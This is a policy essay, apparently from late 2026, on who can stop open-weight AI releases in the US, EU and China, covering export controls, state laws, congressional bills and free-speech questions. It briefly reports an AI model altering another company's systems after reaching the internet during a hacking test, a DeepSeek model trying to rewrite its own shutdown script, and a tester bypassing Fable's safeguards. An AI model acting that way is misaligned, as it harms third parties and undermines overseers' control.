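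Commey's calculation doesn't determine how much weight to give a possible pandemic. The harm from a pandemic is an input, and all the accompanying case evidence comes from hacking. If that input is high enough, controlled access is the better choice even when attackers find substitutes quickly, provided that withholding the model still prevents some of the danger. A developer may also be able to treat biology and hacking differently. If filtering or removable modules work in large models, the developer could permanently leave hazardous biology out of the published weights and time the release according to how fast hospitals and software companies are fixing the flaws the model can find.

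## Who can stop a release in the United States?

American developers do not need the government's permission to publish a model's weights. As of early December 2026, federal officials review some frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, and the review apparently does not cover open weights. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two closed models offline, something it had never tried before. California, New York and Illinois make large developers disclose how they manage risks. Congress is considering several bills that would let officials block a release, but has passed none.

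### The voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 setting up a review of the most advanced AI systems. The government can vet a model for national security risks for up to a month before its public release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Developers may decline to take part. The administration has kept the terms of the review secret, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open-weight models, one of the few details to have become public. The exclusion would apply to both American and Chinese models.

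MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, traces the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, and the campaigners responded by defending the value of open models in general. MacCarthy agrees with them that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt open models from safety reviews.

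Meta's plans show how odd the exemption is. During a hacking test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company had set up the environment wrongly, and it then altered another company's systems. Meta intended to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The review would then exclude the new version because its weights were open, even though Meta could not withdraw it after discovering a problem, as it could with the closed model.

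Reviewers can test a copy of an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to critics who say a review is pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. That is true, but a provider can still cut off a customer who does it through an API.

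The harder objection is that a ban would be difficult to enforce, since copies of published weights spread within minutes. MacCarthy replies that American law applies to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, so a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary businesses would not use it. A criminal gang still might, which is a reason to hold the review before publication, when no copies have spread.

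The review has also become less voluntary than the order suggested. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SI Force, a White House task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They consider the administration's current approach to be, in effect, a licensing regime. Companies had reason to see it that way from the second week of June.

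### The June directive

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says Anthropic let government officials preview Fable 5 and worked with them to reduce its risks. Even so, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its newest releases, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

On Friday 12 June, the week Fable 5 became widely available, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no quick way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

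*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws. It said officials had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government published neither its evidence nor a standard.

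Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June by exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the limits on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after reviewing its security concerns.

Mayer Brown notes that another developer launched its next models on 26 June with only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with officials. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the compulsory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary version. If officials can shut down a model at a few hours' notice, they have little need for a legal power to review it before release.

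### The legal basis

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It normally changes its rules after publishing a proposal and inviting comments. In urgent cases it can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that particular transactions need a licence, starting immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

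In the letter to Anthropic, Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this worry, but finds no precedent for using a rule about a few countries to impose a worldwide requirement.

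The larger doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer sends a request and gets an answer but never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the department's authority to such access, which suggests that its members did not think the department already had that authority.

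Commerce might argue that giving customers access to a model amounts to giving them the technology, because they can copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States do not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on these questions.

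### Could the same power stop a publication of weights?

Publishing weights would remove the government's biggest legal difficulty. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard essay, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. A developer that posts weights on a public website gives them to foreigners, since it can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads them or later gets a copy. A letter like the one Anthropic received would therefore effectively ban publication unless Commerce granted a licence.

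A developer would have a strong reply, however, because the export rules do not cover technology that is already "published", meaning that anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on. President Biden's administration kept that exception when it wrote the first control aimed at weights, in January 2025. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but left out any whose weights were already public, according to *The open weight paradox*, a post on LessWrong. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, so no standing control on weights remains.

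The exception clearly protects someone who passes on Llama or GLM-5.3. It is less clear whether it protects the developer of Harrier, the hypothetical hacking model, on the day before release. The developer could argue that publishing the weights takes them outside the rules. Commerce could answer that the weights are still unpublished when the letter arrives, so the developer needs a licence to publish them. A court might accept either argument, but the government would probably succeed in delaying the release for a while, since few companies would risk penalties by publishing before a court had ruled.

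Sanctions law would be a weaker tool. The Treasury can block many dealings with foreigners in a national emergency, but Congress has barred it from restricting "informational materials", and a developer could plausibly argue that published weights qualify. Neither power gives American officials much control over weights that a foreign company uploads from abroad.

So the government could probably delay an American open-weight release by letter, even though it left open weights out of its review. This is a bad combination because officials would not have tested the model before deciding whether to send the letter, and the developer would have no published standard to meet. Just Security also found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. A power that officials can use against one disfavoured company is a poor safety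 policy, even if they are right about the model.

### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under the law, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, takes its title from this approach.

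The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the law defines to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. The developer must publish a report about the model by the time of release. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments for the new model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those above the revenue threshold can face penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

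An open-weight developer can comply with all of this and still publish a dangerous model, if it is honest about the risks and follows its own framework. California officials cannot veto the release. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the final law, the RAISE Act, much closer to California's. Illinois took the same approach in SB 315.

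SB 53 fits open weights poorly in two ways. A developer can report only the incidents it finds out about, and it can't see what happens on other people's machines. The computing threshold may also miss the relevant models, since Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that even most of the company's 2026 models fell below it.

Disclosure can still influence a release. If Harrier's developer has promised in its framework to withhold any model that lets a gang break into hospitals, the state can penalise the developer for breaking that promise, though the developer could avoid the penalty by promising less.

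### The bills in Congress

Proposals in Congress have become much stricter since the summer. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, which they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

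Three senators were negotiating a separate bill in September: John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account based on aides and others close to the talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text, and they had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

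In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A full discussion draft followed in early December, as did Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who decides, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by December 2026 | Independent organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
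| Senate draft, reported in September 2026 | Still in dispute | The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge this in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October 2026 | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce proves its case that the model is a risk |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft of December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous; models would also have to meet government standards |
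| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent organisations | The regulator would have to approve each advanced model before release |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do not act. Suppose Harrier's developer says it will publish the weights in two weeks. Under the MONITOR Act, the weights would stay private until the regulator approved their release, however long that took. Under the SAFE AI Act, the developer could publish them if the model met the standards and the secretary did not object. The secretary would at least know what was being released, because evaluators would have tested Harrier before the company used it even internally.

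Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge to stop a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. If the case took a month, Harrier would be public before the ruling, unless Commerce had also won an order making the developer wait.

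The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. This omission is serious for a hosted model and worse for an open one, because released weights cannot be recalled if the judge wrongly declines to block them. Hashim also quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who warns that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

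Still, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because in June an official had shut down its two best models by letter, with no hearing and no published evidence. Hashim credits the draft with useful rules on security and on models that escape containment, and notes that Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the draft's language on state laws. Whether a company should write the rules for its own releases is a separate problem.

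The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An emergency order can stop a hosted model at any time, because the company can switch it off, but it can stop an open-weight model only before the weights are published. To stop an open release, the secretary would therefore have to act on test results and a forecast, and "immediate danger" would have to cover harm that begins after publication.

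The rest of the bill also has a timing problem. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the act became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. In only about a year, open models advanced from gpt-oss, released in August 2025, to GLM-5.3, which can produce working attacks.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's servers by mistake. This provision seems a poor fit for a gang that uses Harrier for an attack, because the gang would intend the attack. Courts would also have to decide whether a model still counts as the original developer's after someone else has retrained it.

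Open weights get little attention in these proposals. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not mention them when they announced their outline, and Hashim and colleagues do not mention them in their comparison of the three December bills. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, did find "significant open-source protections" in a House bill that appears to be the June version of FRONTIER. If the same rules apply to open and closed models, the results will depend heavily on which version of a model the evaluators test. Harrier would pass a standard that a model can meet by refusing dangerous requests, even though someone could later train those refusals away.

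The Senate draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. An open model six months behind might not be covered, even though attackers can do more with a downloaded copy than with a stronger model that refuses their requests.

None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, unlike the June draft, the Senate draft and Anthropic's. A state could therefore go further and require worst-case tests before a developer publishes weights. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. So far only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and only one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

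### A safe harbour for open weights

All these bills are about stopping releases, but the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a way to encourage them in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). Leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which normally limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

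Companies that sell access to their models tend to publish too little, and the proposal addresses this. American laboratories release open weights when it suits them, so businesses can't plan around the next version, and many build on Chinese models instead. The leading companies keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Under the proposal, they would get legal protection in return for giving up some control over their models.

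It is also one of the few proposals that make release the normal outcome for a model that passes. A laboratory that held back a harmless model merely to protect its subscriptions would lose the safe harbour.

Evaluation is the difficult part. A schedule puts pressure on evaluators to approve a model by a certain date, whether or not hospitals have repaired the flaws it can find. The laboratory might also prefer that its model fail, since it could then keep both its antitrust protection and the exclusive right to sell the model. The evaluators would therefore need to be free of the laboratory's influence, whether it wants a pass or a fail, and a failed model should trigger a deadline for publishing a safer one. Because the scheme would do nothing about a developer that doesn't want antitrust protection, it could supplement a power to block dangerous releases but not replace it.

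### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a rule of this kind.

The question goes back to the encryption cases of the 1990s, reviewed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated it as an export and refused him permission to publish the program or a paper about it. Bernstein sued and won. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that source code could be protected speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas to each other, much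 as mathematicians use equations.

The panel ruled only on source code that people can read and left the machine version undecided, so the common summary of the case, "code is speech", is too broad. The opinion has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled before the rehearing.

Other courts followed the same reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held the same for a program that unlocked DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted the program's function rather than its expression. The government can therefore sometimes restrict code that counts as speech.

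Rozenshtein argues that weights fall outside this protection. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and people mostly use weights to make a computer do something. Containing information about themselves is not enough to protect weights. A padlock also contains information about itself, and handing someone a padlock is not speech, even if taking it apart is the best way to learn how it works.

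Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. The First Amendment may protect people's right to use a model, as it protects video games, though most users don't need the weights for that. It could also apply to someone who published weights as a protest against regulation, but the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

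The opposite view, set out in an article on the legal site Lawfare, is that language models are models of expressive activity and arguably count as pure speech. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means of serving it. This view seems weak because, although people wrote the training texts to communicate, a company that publishes weights is not usually trying to communicate anything through the numbers. The claim is stronger for a research group that publishes weights so that others can check its findings, and any rule should exempt the accompanying paper and source code.

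Scholars who disagreed about California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, agreed in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that the First Amendment case against it was weak. But no court has settled how the First Amendment applies to weights. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) therefore recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system just when officials needed it.

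### What a licence would need

The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. It ruled that such a board may hold a film back only for a short, fixed time. Within that time, the board must approve the film or go to court, where it must prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film. The court must then decide promptly. In other cases, the justices have also required clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission to people they dislike.

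When Commerce issued the June directive, it published no criteria, set no deadline for its own decision and left Anthropic's customers to start the lawsuit. The MONITOR Act would need a deadline after which a developer could publish the weights if the regulator had not ruled. Anthropic's draft already requires the government to go to court, but it would need a short automatic delay to keep the weights private until the judge decided.

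For Harrier, such a procedure might give officials 30 days to test a modified copy and either clear it or file a case, and give the court another 30 days to rule. The weights would stay private throughout. If officials missed their deadline, the developer could publish. The release of a harmless model would be delayed by at most 30 days if officials cleared it and 60 if they wrongly took it to court. Models not capable enough to need a review would not be delayed.

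*Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Özcan and colleagues would open a frontier model only after credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. If courts decide that weights are speech, Congress probably could not adopt Özcan and colleagues' rule. Officials would have only weeks to convince a judge, with evidence about a model that nobody outside the company has used. They could gather that evidence only if the law let them test the model before the deadline.

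## How do the European Union and China decide, and can one country's line hold?

American officials have little power over weights that a foreign company publishes, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. Beijing's decisions about what to allow therefore matter to anyone who might use these models or suffer an attack that relies on them. The European Union produces few such models, but its AI Act applies to any company that offers one there, wherever the company is based.

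Neither the EU nor China routinely requires developers to get safety approval before publishing weights. Both have powers that could stop a release, and in October 2026 China began requiring registration before certain AI exports.

### The European exemption for open source

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In its July 2025 guidelines on these duties, the European Commission, the EU's executive, generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate text, speech, images or video. Lark, the small hypothetical model that summarises medical notes, would probably fall below that training threshold.

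A provider of an open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. If the provider is outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. All providers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that impose extra terms on companies with many users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 fails on this reading, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. GLM-5.3's licence is harder to judge. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms, and Z.AI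 could argue that its security review is one, but the review applies only to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. GLM-5.3 Flash has the plain MIT licence, which contains no such term.

The exemption mostly spares providers paperwork. A model loses it if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which depends on whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models.

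### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For most language models, a provider can estimate the number as

*operations* = 6 × *weights used for each token* × *tokens of training text*

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The law therefore presumes that this open-weight model has systemic risk, without any decision by the Commission. DeepSeek v3 has more weights, 671 billion, but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its training on 14.8 trillion tokens works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although DeepSeek reported better scores than Llama's on most tests.

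The Commission can correct such misses. It can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can also change the threshold.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble calls this notice especially important for planned open-source releases, because enforcement may be harder after release. In the same notice, the provider can argue, with test results as support, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. If the Commission has designated a model individually, the provider can ask for a new assessment after six months.

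The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so the provider of an open model could argue that its model is not advanced enough to belong in the category. That argument would be weak for Harrier, the hypothetical model that finds and exploits software flaws, if safeguards kept attackers from using the better closed models.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. The amendments mainly concerned the timetable for regulating high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the open-source exemption or the 10²⁵ presumption.

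### Can the Commission recall a model?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself. If it considers it necessary, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No order to restrict or recall an open-weight model appears to have become public by early December.

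A recall would probably lead European companies to stop using the model, but it would not affect a copy that a gang had already downloaded. A year before these powers began, Özcan and colleagues judged that existing governance was not equipped for risks of this kind.

The Commission's power to restrict a model is more useful before the weights are published. Suppose Harrier's developer already sells hosted access in Europe and announces that it will publish the weights in a month. The Commission could evaluate Harrier and order the developer to keep the weights private. It is less clear that the Commission could do this if Harrier had never been on the European market, because under the Act a provider is someone who has put a model on that market. A developer that publishes the weights before offering the model in Europe may therefore avoid such an order.

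People who alter a published model mostly fall outside these rules. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes far less. A stranger who removes Harrier's refusals and uploads the result would therefore have no duties as a model provider, so the Commission would have to make sure the original developer had tested a version without refusals.

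### China's rules at home

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The rules don't cover research or companies that use a model only internally. They plainly cover DeepSeek's chatbot, but it is not obvious that they cover a file of weights posted on a website. They don't apply to a foreigner who runs the weights abroad.

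Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for efforts to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, noting that the phrase dates from a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. Xi's next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control.

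China's technical experts have become more explicit about the risks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issues a safety framework each year under the guidance of the internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in the 2025 edition about abuse of open-source models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, lists faults in both open and closed models. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. The company behind a closed model sets the rules for its safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. TC260 also warns that AI lets people without technical skill carry out complex cyberattacks. The framework is guidance, so a developer can publish weights without following it.

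### The October draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) carries the official text. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately.

The restrictions could apply to models with at least two trillion weights, such as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, or to models with certain world-leading abilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The draft's criteria also include more than 10²⁶ training operations and abilities among the world's top ten, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

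How strictly the draft treats a model depends on how it leaves the country. In 谢 and 黄 (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a commerce ministry spokesperson explained most of the distinctions:

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Access through an API or app, or a light version on the user's own device | Does not count as exporting the technology |
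| New open-source release of a restricted model | Automatic licence, in principle as soon as the company files |
| Installation of a restricted model on computers abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own foreign cloud |
| Any export of a model trained on the state's core data | Banned |

Installing a restricted model for one known foreign customer can require a full licence, while releasing it to the whole world gets an automatic one, which reverses the usual order of concern. The spokesperson explained this by saying that China wants to support open-source innovation. This approach makes sense as industrial policy, or if officials mainly want to stop rivals from acquiring Chinese technology on private terms, but it makes little sense as protection against misuse.

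Registration is not a safety review either. The main items companies must report are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price, which suit a sale better than a file anyone can download. The account 玉渊谭天 reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing. Its report was meant to reassure the market, but two releases in six days suggest a light procedure.

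The draft might treat Harrier differently. The ministries want to restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws and to ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. Harrier does the first and could probably do the second. If officials applied the ban to general models that can write attacks, the automatic licence would not help, because it covers restricted technologies, not banned ones. If they applied it only to specialised attack tools, Harrier could be released like any other open model. How officials apply the ban matters more for safety than the two-trillion line, since a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one.

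### Will China go further?

There are signs that China may restrict open releases. In July, Reuters reported that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open ones. RANE (2026) adds that they discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. The October draft then provided for a list, a licence and a register, which would let the government block open releases just by withdrawing the automatic licence. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by the American think tank CNAS in October 2026, described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's attitude.

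DeepSeek has also tightened its own procedure. Under a policy of 3 December, it requires a separate approval before releasing the weights of a model it has cleared for hosted use, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model people can already download and with the leading closed models. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Published weights don't include those filters, so the gap between the figures is a good argument for separate approvals. DeepSeek may be anticipating a government rule, or it may hope to make one unnecessary.

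China still has strong reasons to keep releasing open models. Webster writes that they put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring start-ups investors and staff, may win customers for Chinese clouds, and undercut expensive American models. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently found their risks acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because people in China need verified identities to reach a large audience online and the state watches them closely. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to change it. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out a week after Webster wrote, and their release weakens one reason for calm, that Chinese open models were far behind the best American ones at hacking.

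On balance, China now has most of the means to stop a release, but its current policy is to allow releases. That could change quickly if someone used a Chinese open model in a serious attack on Chinese hospitals or banks. Without such an attack, officials have more to lose from ending open releases generally than from blocking an occasional model.

### What one country's restraint buys

If an American developer withholds Harrier and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model six months later, the American decision has delayed the open release of such a model by six months. The length of the delay depends on how many other countries could produce one.

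Suppose two countries each have developers who would publish a model like Harrier after a year on average, and the two groups work independently. The rates add, as in Commey's calculation, so the first release comes after six months on average. If one country stops its developers, the average wait doubles to a year. With five such countries, the first release comes after 2.4 months on average, and if one country stops its developers, the wait grows by only 18 days.

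The real situation is closer to two countries than five. Hedlin cites a count of significant AI models in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and Britain. A restriction in either leading country could therefore usefully delay the open release of the most advanced models, and an agreement between them could delay it much longer. The Commission could keep a European Harrier private, but these figures show that such models would be rare.

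The example assumes that neither country's developers learn from the other's models. If Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models, a stricter American line could slow them too, but only if it covered hosted access as well as weights.

### Where controls can reach foreign weights

Once someone has published a model abroad, a government can still act on what people need to use it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

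American chip controls can slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they don't restrict access to weights that are already public, and a small model will run on hardware that millions of people own. The controls may also encourage open releases. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while they train their next models. If they publish the weights, companies elsewhere can supply the chips. Many of those companies use American chips, and Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead also helps Chinese models spread.

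Platforms that host the files are easier to reach. The United States could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model, but people could still get it from ModelScope, a similar platform run by Alibaba, or directly from each other. The order would mainly stop casual users.

Cloud providers have more influence over the largest models. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, and few people own the hardware to run Kimi K3. Companies that sell ready-made access to K3 can refuse suspicious customers, but those that rent out bare machines usually do not know what their customers run. To enforce a ban, they would have to inspect customers' work or check their identities, and even then a gang could move to a provider in another country. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) nevertheless recommends relying on firms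 that provide access to models and dropping export controls that miss their aims, which seems right for the largest models.

Requiring developers to check who downloads a model would be more drastic. An article on Just Security argues that export controls on open models would impose this requirement, ending open access while doing little about domestic misuse. It recommends deciding model by model instead.

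Governments can also forbid organisations to use a model. By mid-October, the United States had neither banned Chinese open models in general nor put their makers on its trade blacklist over alleged distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American alternatives. But the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called sanctions "on the table", according to Lawfare.

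A ban on using a model works when the people it is meant to protect are the ones who obey it. If a ministry fears that a foreign model writes insecure code or slants its answers, it can tell its staff not to use the model, which largely removes the danger to the ministry. But criminals will ignore a ban. If a foreign company publishes Harrier and the United States bans it, the hospital's security staff will delete their copy but the gang will keep using it, so only the defenders lose the model. Once a model is public, governments would usually do better to let defenders use it and help them fix the flaws it finds.

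### Countries that build on other people's weights

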